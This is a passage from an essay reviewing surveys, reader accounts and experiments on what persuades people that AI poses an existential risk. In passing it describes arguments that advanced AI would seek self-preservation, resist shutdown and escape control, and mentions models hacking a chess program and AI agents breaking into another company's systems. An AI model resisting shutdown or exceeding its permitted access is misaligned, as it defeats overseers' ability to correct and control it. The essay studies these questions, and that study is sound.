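But most of this reading wasn't about AI. Among the 111 people who first heard of effective altruism from a book, about 30% named William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and 21% named Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, both mainly about helping people effectively. Only about five named *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, though others mentioned it under LessWrong. LessWrong's share fell from 39% in 2014 to less than 10% in 2024, which may only mean that effective altruism had found many other ways to recruit people.

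Texts were the most common way for LessWrong users to find the site. In the forum's census at the end of 2023, which 558 people answered, 28.5% had found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and another 16.3% through a link on Alexander's blogs, compared with 11.1% through friends. The novel also came first, with 21.5%, among people who had joined in the previous five years, after Yudkowsky had finished writing it. These figures give some support to Alexander's joke about MIT students who privately credit the fan fiction. But the question was about how people found the forum, and they may have become worried about AI much later, or not at all. LessWrong's *Surveys* page lists further censuses from December 2024 and December 2025, in which the order may differ.

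It is harder to find out what brought people into AI safety itself. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers the background, personality and opinions of about 125 alignment researchers, but not how they came to the subject. Only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. Most had arrived after the period that Open Philanthropy's survey covers best, many of them around or after the release of ChatGPT, so they may have been influenced by different things than people who became involved between 2015 and 2018.

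Some people probably became concerned about AI risk through videos. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, surveyed people interested in AI safety. In a comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the survey's organiser estimates from the timing of the answers that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles could reach many interested people, though his viewers may already have been worried when they found him. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, by contrast, about 2% of men and fewer than 1% of women had first heard of the movement from a video other than a TED talk.

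Another comment under the same post describes a survey that addresses the question much more directly. Its 70 respondents answered detailed questions about arguments for AI risk, which the commenter sums up as "what converted you" and offers to share privately in anonymised form. Seventy people would be too few to rank the canonical texts with much confidence, but they could say whether an argument had changed their minds, which Open Philanthropy didn't ask its respondents.

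None of these surveys gives a figure for how many people came to the subject through AI systems, and other evidence is thin. In *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon describes spending 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post a certain kind of writing, and all of them included LessWrong in their suggestions. People who ask that question already have something to publish, so they may not be new to the subject. A chatbot could also draw someone to the subject by being more capable than they expected, as happened to Bengio. Someone who was alarmed by ChatGPT and then asked it to recommend a book could truthfully tick "book", and the surveyor would never learn about the chatbot.

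## What readers believed before they opened the book

Surveys that ask what convinced people of AI risk rarely ask what they believed beforehand. Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist who helps run Finland's effective altruism group, did ask, but only people she knew. Friends who worried about AI kept sending her links that didn't convince her, and it took her a long time to think of asking what they had read before they were convinced. Most often, they said that AI risk had seemed important to them from the start, and that this was why they had begun reading about it.

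If her friends are typical, the canonical texts mostly confirm what readers already believed. Her friends are a small group and may misremember, but there is also reason to expect answers like theirs in general, because people who already lean towards a book's conclusion are more likely to get through every stage between hearing of it and writing about it.

### From hearing of a book to writing about it

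Suppose 100,000 people might read a book about AI risk. Of these, 10,000 have a prior leaning, such as a long-standing interest in where technology is going, and 90,000 don't. In this invented example, the percentages in brackets are the share of each group that gets through the stage.

| Stage | With the leaning | Without it | Share with the leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might read the book | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
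| Hear of it (60% and 30%) | 6,000 | 27,000 | 18% |
| Finish it (40% and 10%) | 2,400 | 2,700 | 47% |
| Stay in the discussion (50% and 20%) | 1,200 | 540 | 69% |
| Publish an account (10% and 5%) | 120 | 27 | 82% |

No single stage favours the inclined group by more than four to one, but the advantages multiply to 40 (2 × 4 × 2.5 × 2). Someone who read all 147 accounts would find that about four out of five writers were already inclined. The example assumes nothing about the book's effect. The 120 inclined writers might have gone from 5% to 40%, or they might not have moved at all. Selection explains why leanings are common in published accounts, but it doesn't show that the book had no effect on those writers.

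Readers drop out, or nearly do, at each of these stages. The pseudonymous LessWrong user dvd, whose background is in social science and national security, wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*. Dvd was already a regular reader of Scott Alexander's blog and picked the book up because of Alexander's review. Hyvärinen borrowed *Superintelligence* from the library in 2019 but soon gave up because she found it boring and had other things to do that summer. She finished it two years later, mainly because she had become an organiser and people were listening to her hesitant opinions about AI.

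One writer's friend, who does research on algorithms, read both *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*. He thought the first was "a bit nuts" and that Stuart Russell, who wrote the second, was "clearly not a madman", but he decided that the subject was too weird and stayed out of it. We know what he thought only because she wrote it down. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists in London, Garfinkel (2018) said that sceptical AI researchers generally don't read all the writing on the subject and explain where they disagree. He added that sceptics who aren't experts worry about sounding ignorant and have little reason to become experts in something they doubt.

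Doubters also have to be willing to publish their views, and more of them will be if their audience asks to hear from them. Hyvärinen was afraid that people would "get mad at me for admitting I did not like Superintelligence". Dvd found it easier, having seen people wonder in several LessWrong posts how outsiders were taking the book.

### The leanings that readers mention

Fourteen of the readers described so far say something about how they came to their views: Guyer, cipher, Nielsen, the Doof Media reviewer, Bengio, Altman, the London cyclist, Shlegeris, Tallinn, Nanda, Pearl, Mike, the Lossfunk founder and Gowers. Eight mention something that probably made the conclusion easier to accept.

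The most common starting point was an early interest in powerful AI or unease about it, which four readers had (Nielsen, the Doof Media reviewer, Guyer and Altman). Three had spent time among effective altruists or on LessWrong. The cyclist was an effective altruist but still didn't believe the man from DeepMind. Tallinn was used to judging arguments as a programmer judges code, and most people who enjoy LessWrong share his trust in explicit reasoning. Five started with views or habits that made them harder to convince. Bengio thought AI research was on a good path, cipher found the arguments simplistic, Mike thought extinction by AI was science fiction, the Lossfunk founder expected very intelligent beings to have rational goals, and Gowers avoided the subject. Pearl's endorsement is too short to show any earlier view. These are rough counts of what people chose to mention, and several people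 fit in two groups.

Utilitarian ethics, which judges actions by how much good they do for everyone affected, appears in these accounts mostly through effective altruism. It affects what people do about a risk more than how big they think the risk is. Someone who cares about all future generations may give up a career over a 1% chance of extinction, while someone who doesn't may do nothing about a 5% chance. So utilitarian views probably do more to keep people in the discussion about AI than to convince them that the risk is real.

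Readers cite science fiction more often as a reason for doubt than as a reason for belief. Mike and the cyclist both used the phrase to explain why they hadn't taken the danger seriously. At a role-playing convention in 2016, Hyvärinen played a terminally ill teenage hacker who tearfully releases a superintelligent AI because it promises never to forget her. The organisers explained afterwards that a real AI researcher had devised the thought experiment behind the game. She enjoyed the game and thought it was good that nobody would have to worry about that in real life.

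A prior leaning helps explain belief in AI risk only if it is more common among convinced readers than among similar unconvinced readers. There are far fewer accounts from unconvinced readers.

### A reader who wanted to be convinced

Hyvärinen was not convinced of AI risk, although she had most of the leanings that ought to have made her a believer and had reasons to want to be one. She was committed to effective altruism, found the idea of saving the world motivating, and had a master's degree in computer science and several years of paid work in machine learning. People she admired worked on AI safety. She wrote that her life might be easier if she could press a button and be convinced "on a deep rational understanding level". If effective altruism was wrong about something so big, she might have to leave the movement.

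One reader had learned at university that AI was statistics and programming, and that its real dangers were biased data, weapons, surveillance and lost jobs. When effective altruists began talking to her about extinction, she found one reason after another not to form an opinion: misuse mattered more, she hadn't read enough, she wasn't talented enough to help. For a while she decided that "AI" at work and "AI" in effective altruism were two different things with the same name. She dropped that idea when she saw an advertisement for an AI safety course that sounded a lot like her job.

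In 2021 one reader finished *Superintelligence* and told her friends that parts of it were so weird that she now took AI risk "way less seriously". She thought the book explained well why the obvious safety measures fail. But one of Bostrom's ideas for giving an AI good values involved approximating the values of AIs built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse, and this made even the sensible parts harder for her to believe. She liked *Human Compatible* much better. Russell wrote about present-day systems, and his equations were "actually math". His book persuaded her that the subject was not "random nonsense", but the problem still looked very far from anything she could do with the methods she knew.

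She doubted the first step in the five-step outline of the case for AI risk. She readily accepted the second, that developers don't know how to give AI the goals they intend. She already found it hard to make small models do what she wanted, and couldn't see why anyone thought safe AI was possible. But she was "fairly sure deep learning alone will not result in AGI", meaning human-level AI. She acknowledged that this was a gut feeling she'd had before she found that Russell agreed. She was writing in 2022, about models like GPT-3. As the sceptical account of these books predicts, her earlier view did much to determine how she responded to them, but in her case it helped leave her unconvinced.

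She also found evidence that the texts do persuade people. On an online AI safety course with hundreds of participants, she looked for people who had worked in machine learning before they became worried, and asked what had convinced them. Three replied, and all said that *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. People who sign up for such a course are not a random sample, but these three had a technical background like hers, and the same book had the opposite effect on them. The course's designer said he found neither book very persuasive, and guessed that she was unconvinced largely because she was being unusually rigorous.

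### Two reviewers who moved but were not persuaded

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dvd recalls believing before reading the book that AI posed serious economic, social and military risks. Dvd considered extinction far-fetched, something for a few experts to think about, like asteroid strikes. Dvd also found it suspicious that talk of extinction suited AI executives so well, because it made their products sound powerful and distracted people from present harms. And dvd thought technology companies wouldn't kill everyone, because there is no profit in it.

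Yudkowsky and Soares removed two of these reasons for doubt. They want to stop the companies, so dvd no longer suspected them of hype. They also argue that nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it becomes dangerous, so a company could build a dangerous one by accident while trying to get rich. Dvd found this much more plausible than somebody deliberately building a machine to make paper clips. The book moved dvd towards worry, but dvd said it "definitely did not convince me".

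Three objections remained:

- Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's desires will be strange and unpredictable, then assume that it will want to survive. Dvd couldn't find the argument for this in the book. (Bostrom's instrumental convergence supplies one.)
- They assume that its desires will be boundless. Dvd would gladly be rid of the mosquitoes in the back yard but doesn't spray them, because that would also kill the butterflies and fireflies. An AI with several goals would face such trade-offs too.
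- They divide history into a time when AI is too weak to kill everyone and a time when it can't fail. Dvd expects a period in between, when an AI might attack and lose.

Each objection is to a particular step, and the first two concern premises that Bostrom's readers must also supply or accept. A reader who only wanted to confirm earlier doubts would have had little reason to concede the other points.

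In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, a second reviewer, a Spaniard of about forty, followed dvd's example and listed leanings on both sides. The reviewer is bookish and loves truth-seeking, and was drawn to the rationalist community for those reasons but put off by its obsession with AI apocalypse. The reviewer also distrusts long chains of hypotheticals and is happy to defer to experts. The book clarified the argument and raised the reviewer's estimate of the risk. But the idea of an AI that nobody can test, correct or understand, and that strikes without warning, seemed to the reviewer to combine too many unlikely misfortunes and to have a "theological rather than scientific vibe".

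The Spanish reviewer and dvd both called themselves unconvinced, but both put the risk quite high. The Spanish reviewer suggested about 20%. In the comments under the first review, dvd accepted at least a 10% chance that superintelligence, if built within 20 years, would lead to something very bad, such as most people dying or suffering severely. The London cyclist also arrived at about 20%, yet counts as someone who came to worry. Whether readers call themselves convinced is therefore a poor measure of how likely they think disaster is. Readers who compare their own estimate with a title about everyone dying may feel unpersuaded, even when the same estimate would alarm someone else.

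### What AI experts had heard of

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who know AI well, whether or not they had read any of these books. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who took part, about two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers.

Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, while 21% knew it at least fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) The better people knew the idea, the less they tended to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (correlation −0.23) or that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" (correlation −0.30). These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.23 means that differences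 in familiarity are associated with only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

Field suggests that some people are sceptical more because they don't know the arguments than because they reject them. That would mean some people are persuaded to worry when they learn about instrumental convergence. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary, which would produce the same correlation between familiarity and worry even if no argument had changed anyone's mind. A person's job could also cause both. Safety researchers have to know these terms, and their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also scored about two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, which is a guess, this small group alone would create a correlation of nearly −0.2 between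 familiarity and agreement, even if familiarity made no difference among the rest.

The low response rate may add to the effect. People who know the literature and think it is nonsense have little reason to answer a stranger's email about it, and their absence makes knowledge and worry seem more closely linked.

Many respondents also held these beliefs without knowing the terms for them. About half expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is a large part of what instrumental convergence means. Of all respondents, whether or not they knew the term, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% thought people overstate those risks, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

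Field found that opinions fell into two clusters, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and another that treats it as an agent that may escape control. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, similarly attributes expert disagreement mainly to sincere differences in underlying assumptions rather than financial interest. He says that many of the worried have given up fortunes they could have made building AI, and that the sceptics want to stay alive more than they want to be rich. If he is right, a reader's prior leaning is often an assumption about what AI is. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will find an argument about its drives irrelevant, and may never learn the argument's name.

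### When the argument weakens

A belief that came from an argument should weaken when the argument does. If a book raised a reader's confidence from 20% to 56%, and the reader later decides that its evidence should have multiplied the odds by two instead of five, their confidence should drop to about 33%, unless they have since found other evidence. If the belief came from a leaning they already had, it probably won't change.

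Believers had an occasion for this test when Garfinkel, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments. He saw little reason to expect the sudden jump in ability that they describe. In their stories, researchers also give a goal to a system that is already very capable. But in machine learning, he pointed out, developers usually shape a system's behaviour through feedback while it gradually becomes more capable. Machine learning can also already teach systems to do things that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter, so he doubted that the complexity of human preferences was such a deadly obstacle. He didn't consider any of these objections decisive.

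He proposed treating "justification drift" as a warning sign, like a car's "check engine light". If a community's interest in AI stays the same while its reasons keep changing, motivated reasoning may be the cause. When an audience member asked whether he had seen this happen, he said he had, to some extent in himself. Concern about accidents with superintelligent AI had first drawn him in, but he now gave relatively more weight to the danger that AI would destabilise relations between great powers. He had also met technical researchers who used to worry about an intelligence explosion and were still worried, for reasons that didn't depend on one.

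*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) shows how much of *Superintelligence* depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Without one, a decisive strategic advantage and a treacherous turn both become less likely, and people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Later arguments don't depend on such a jump, but they tend to reach milder conclusions.

| Argument | Source of the danger | Needs a sudden jump? | Conclusion |
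|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | AI with the wrong goals | Yes | Existential catastrophe is likely |
| Paul Christiano and Katja Grace | AI with the wrong goals | No | Human values gradually lose influence, which may or may not count as existential |
| Misuse, war and competition | What people and states do with AI | No | Serious harm, rarely existential |

Adamczewski adds that advocates had worked out the newer arguments in less detail. This favours the sceptical reading, since we might expect people with good new reasons to spell them out. But the milder conclusions count against it, because someone who used to expect extinction and now expects a slow loss of human influence has changed their conclusion as well as their reasons.

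At least one reader of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lowered an estimate when the argument weakened. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview in which Garfinkel sets out his criticisms. A listener wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that straight after reading the book they would probably have given a 50% chance to a takeoff of under six months this century. Their estimate had fallen to 10–30% by the time of the interview, and was 5–20% afterwards. These figures are for one premise, and the listener could have lowered them while remaining just as worried about AI overall.

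One could defend people who changed their reasons by saying that they had learned something. Most of the classic writing came before the rise of deep learning. A LessWrong user argued that the successes of narrow AI systems had made the jump unnecessary to the case, because if developers can build the dangerous abilities one by one, they don't need a self-improving AI to do most of the work. More evidence has arrived since, including the models that hacked a chess program and the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems. This evidence supports the first two steps of the outline, and people who believe in AI risk today can reasonably cite it. But it can't be why people kept their belief in 2018, even if it suggests they were right to.

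Some believers may never have relied on the premise that Garfinkel attacked. One commenter on Adamczewski's post had the impression that many people who prepared for a sudden jump thought it less than 50% likely, but bad enough to be worth preparing for. If so, an argument that the jump is improbable would give them no reason to stop preparing.

Another commenter doubted that individuals had changed their reasons much. There were surely people in 2010 who mainly feared that bad people would misuse AI, and by 2019 the community included more of them. Suppose that 100 people worry about AI because they expect a sudden jump, and that criticism persuades all of them that it won't happen. Sixty stop worrying and leave, and the other forty stay because they find a slower route to disaster convincing. Then 100 newcomers arrive who are worried about misuse and war. To an outsider, the community has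 grown from 100 to 140 and replaced all of its reasons, so its belief seems immune to refutation, even though most of the original believers gave it up when their argument failed.

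## What happens when people are given the arguments

Researchers who give a text to people who didn't ask for it can count all the readers it fails to move. Many of those readers would otherwise have returned *Superintelligence* to the library unfinished, as Hyvärinen did in 2019, and would never have written about it. Who reads the text also no longer depends on a taste for science fiction or a friend on LessWrong.

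Some selection remains, because people can refuse to take part, skim the text or drop out. A rise in worry after reading also isn't necessarily caused by the text, since people who answer the same question twice in one sitting may change their answer out of carelessness or because they have guessed what the researcher hopes to hear. The best remedy is to randomly assign some people to read the text and others to read something else or nothing. If the two groups then differ by more than chance can explain, the text caused the difference. Researchers have tested material about AI risk this way, though mostly headlines and short extracts, and have also run several looser tests.

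### Which readings AI researchers liked

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory readings on AI safety to randomly chosen authors from three big machine-learning conferences. The 28 participants rated each reading from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ranked highest, and Stuart Russell's writing ranked in the middle. Readings by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, whose reports many people already worried about AI admire, ranked lowest.

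The respondents wanted to hear from other AI researchers and see evidence from real systems. They disliked philosophy, speculation and talk of extinction. Field quotes Steinhardt's distinction between an "engineering approach", which starts from problems that existing systems already have, and a "philosophy approach", which is about what very advanced systems would be like in the limit.

But people can like a text without being persuaded by it. Steinhardt discusses the dangers only in part of the last of his four posts and never explicitly claims that AI could wipe out humanity, so a respondent could agree with every word and be no more worried than before. One commenter on the results pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. Another suggested asking people how much each reading had changed their minds, which Gates and Burns hadn't done. A third wanted to see the same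 essays tested again under different authors' names, to find out how much Steinhardt's success owed to his standing in the field. Nobody seems to have had the time or money for that. Gates's own talk tied for second place, and the respondents probably knew who was running the survey.

### What researchers said after an interview

Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March of that year, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. In each interview, Gates raised the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. These are roughly the second and third steps in the outline of the case for AI risk.

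Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates also asked 58 interviewees during the interview whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes.

The figure of 24 out of 58 overstates how often one conversation changed people's minds. Gates only made this a standard question in later interviews, and tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. If the 39 people who weren't asked would all have said no, the share would drop from 41% to 25%. Changing their minds about "anything" could also include becoming more sceptical. The 51% figure has the same ambiguity, and it depends on people's own judgement of how they had changed, which Graham and Coppock found to be unreliable. Dropouts can't explain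 the 51%, since 95% of the researchers replied when Gates's team contacted them again.

The transcripts contain some evidence that doesn't depend on self-assessment. Thirty researchers said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, yet nine of them also estimated when it would. In the four cases that the analysts checked, the estimate came later in the conversation, so these people may have changed their minds as they talked. However, four of the nine put human-level AI more than 200 years away, which is not far from saying never.

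An interviewer can also answer each objection as it comes up, which no author can do for a reader.

### What an article or a video does to an estimate

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study that Alexia Georgiadis ran for the group, which campaigns to make existential risks better known. She showed news articles and videos to 500 American and Dutch adults, recruited online in ten groups of 50. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% before they saw the material to 20.3% afterwards. Videos worked better than articles, and a CNN clip that featured Stephen Hawking seems to have done especially well. One reader of the results attributed this to Hawking's reputation as a genius, and another to the smooth delivery of another speaker, James Barrat.

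Georgiadis had no comparison group. Everyone saw something about AI and extinction and then answered the same question again, so some of the 6.8-point rise may have come from people recognizing what the survey was about and adjusting their answers. She also didn't measure how long the effect lasted.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, included a dummy argument in a similar test, which *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls a "small and scrappy poll". In the main round, 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a second estimate. Ten of the arguments were real. The dummy had the same introduction, announcing an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

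The real arguments raised estimates by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Overall, 65% of people gave the same answer as before, 20% went up and 15% went down. The dummy argument was the third worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. So people may call an argument compelling without being moved by it, or even understanding what it was about. This is another reason not to read much into the ratings that Gates and Burns collected.

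Some of the changes in people's answers were noise. People who used a slider changed their answers more often, in both directions, than people who typed a number, presumably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners constantly use it. One reader of the results offered a good explanation, which is that the text gave 5% as an example of the risk that experts see, while participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. A typical participant who took the experts seriously therefore had a reason to lower their estimate.

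In an earlier round of 40 people, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve left them unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. So a few lines of objection were enough to reverse the effect, at least in a small sample. Book authors choose which objections to mention and can answer them without rebuttal, so conditions favour persuasion much more for someone reading *Superintelligence* alone than they did for those 40 people.

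The way researchers ask matters too. In a survey, Noah Wilson asked people directly whether three minutes of material had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% said they had become more concerned. AI Impacts instead compared two estimates from each person, and the second was higher for only 20% of people. The material also differed, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

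A later test made sure that people had done the reading. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. They kept the 97 who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right. After reading, these people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for the first change is overwhelming: the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. (That measures how sure we can be that opinion moved, and says nothing about how far.)

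The result was inconclusive on loss of human control, the topic closest to AI risk as defined here. Hou and colleagues asked, for example, whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI systems. They used different questions on this topic before and after, always in the same order, so a difference between the questions could have hidden a real change in opinion or created the appearance of one. They did the same for safety testing, which makes that result less certain than it looks. The question about society was identical both times, but people can become more pessimistic about AI's effect on society because of jobs or fake videos without expecting extinction.

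In the main experiment, another 718 people read neutral articles about AI, in versions that did or didn't describe the systems in human terms, such as how they "think". The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues conclude that people may respond more to a text's substance than to its style. That mildly supports people who say an argument changed their mind, though the Doomsday packet was more alarming in both tone and content.

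### Tests with a comparison group

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran by far the largest test, with 10,800 people across three experiments. They randomly assigned participants to see five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none. Compared with people who saw no headlines, those who saw the existential ones rated AI's capacity to cause catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third.

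A quarter of a point is one sixteenth of the scale's range. Because participants were randomly assigned, we can be fairly confident that the headlines caused the difference. But the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so a participant could give a higher answer after coming to think AI more powerful, without thinking disaster more probable. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and separated the two ideas in later experiments. They report no later follow-up.

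The headlines also didn't change people's main worries, which were bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for a similar reason.

Experts might react differently, since they know more and have more settled views. Field randomly gave each AI expert in his survey one of four readings. One was an extract from Russell called "Myths and Moonshine". Another came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of where AI may be heading in the near future. The third came from an old essay by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies. The fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Before and after reading, the experts said how far they agreed with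 nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".

Readers' answers hardly changed, whichever text they got. The answers shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Readers found Russell's extract the most plausible, and some were scathing about what they had read. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that anyone with a scientific brain knows better than to extend a line on a graph.

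This is too little evidence to support Field's view that experts hold robust worldviews that a text can't easily shift. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, and the extracts took less than five minutes to read. A shift as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found would have been very hard to detect in a sample of this size, so the experts' views may have shifted as much as the public's did.

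### An evening at Harvard

None of these tests used a canonical text in full. The closest is a survey at a Harvard book event in March 2026, where Soares summarized the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming nobody seriously impedes AI companies, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 61% kept the same estimate, 33% raised it and 7% lowered it.

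Soares was testing his own talk, there was no comparison group, and about half the audience didn't complete both surveys. The audience was also at 50% before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median answer to nearly the same question was 5%, which suggests that the talk drew people who were already unusually worried about AI.

The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. People's starting estimates didn't predict who would change them. These results are what we would expect if the argument itself persuaded people, rather than a prior leaning towards its conclusion, since newcomers have the most to learn from it.

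Before the talk, people who had already heard a great deal about AI risk gave much the same estimates as people who had heard little. If the arguments raise estimates permanently, the experienced group should have started higher. Perhaps the effect had worn off, or the experienced group had since heard good objections. Or newcomers who spend an evening at a talk with that title may already be unusually worried.

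### Eight weeks of argument

An hour may be too short, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a far longer attempt. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried participants were specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. For eight weeks both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

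At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. By the end, that had risen to 0.12%, while the worried group's estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard during the project weren't why their estimates changed.

The two groups' odds changed by similar proportions, although in percentage points only the worried group seems to have moved. The sceptics' odds rose by a fifth and the worried group's fell by a quarter. This hardly mattered because the gap was so wide. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end.

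The sceptics and the worried group could each summarise the other's arguments well, which counts against Field's suggestion that sceptics mainly lack familiarity with the arguments, at least for people like these. Both groups gave powerful AI roughly a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted any argument with many theoretical steps. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this distrust was right, and that a long argument isn't good enough if it fails to persuade clever people with a good forecasting record.

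The sceptics said a demonstration would move them, for example an evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the institute calculated that the answer to one of the best such questions, arriving in 2030, would on average close only about 5% of the gap. Since then, AI agents at OpenAI have broken into another company's systems. That is at least the kind of evidence the sceptics had in mind, so repeating the study today might give a different result.

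This project has come closer than any other to making people hear every round of the argument, and the economist Trammell's prediction that most would stay unpersuaded looks right. But the institute had chosen these people because they disagreed strongly, and people with strong opinions are the hardest to persuade. Scholars in other fields aren't much more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had worked with an opponent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave an answer amounting to "it's complicated".

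### A class on eating meat

Philosophers have run a better test of a similar claim on another subject. Gowers avoided Singer's *Animal Liberation* in case it made him a vegetarian, and the primatologist Jane Goodall says it made her one. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer looked at what happens when students get such arguments as homework. Before the study, Singer and Cokelet expected the students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he had found that philosophy professors condemn eating meat more than other professors do but report eating about as much of it.

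Researchers divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One read a ten-page article by James Rachels against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article by Peter Singer about giving to charity. The university's dining cards then showed what 495 of the students bought. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. About a week after the class, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

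The arguments did change what students thought and bought, so Schwitzgebel was wrong. But more than half of those who had just studied the case against factory farming still didn't accept it, a much weaker effect than Gowers had heard Singer's book had. Students who read Singer's own article were, if anything, less willing than the others to give up luxuries.

The experiment had flaws. Students weren't assigned to groups strictly at random, and all the teaching assistants who led discussions about meat were vegetarians. Agreement ranged from 27% to 59% depending on the assistant, so the person leading the discussion may have mattered as much as the article, though some of that variation is chance. The students also got a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Only about a third used it, and in both groups just 10% of those students chose something vegetarian.

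*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) repeated the test with teaching assistants with varied diets. Among students who took the classes, meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, while students who hadn't taken them bought as much meat as before. Half the classes also watched graphic footage from factory farms, which made no detectable difference to students' opinions.

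The earlier effect lasted at least several weeks. The pandemic stopped the researchers from following up for longer the second time, but they describe a similar trial in economics classes at Occidental College, where students learned about meat's effects on the climate and on health. The share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. In *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) found that a 20-minute film could greatly change what viewers intended to eat without changing what they ate.

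### Small averages and dramatic accounts

In a single sitting, material about AI risk has typically raised people's average estimate of the risk by one to seven percentage points. AI Impacts found that more than 60% of people didn't change their estimates at all, as did Kestin and Soares. Comparing odds is fairer when groups started with very different estimates.

| Test | What people got | Before | After | Odds multiplied by about |
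|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | One argument | 24% | 25% | 1.1 |
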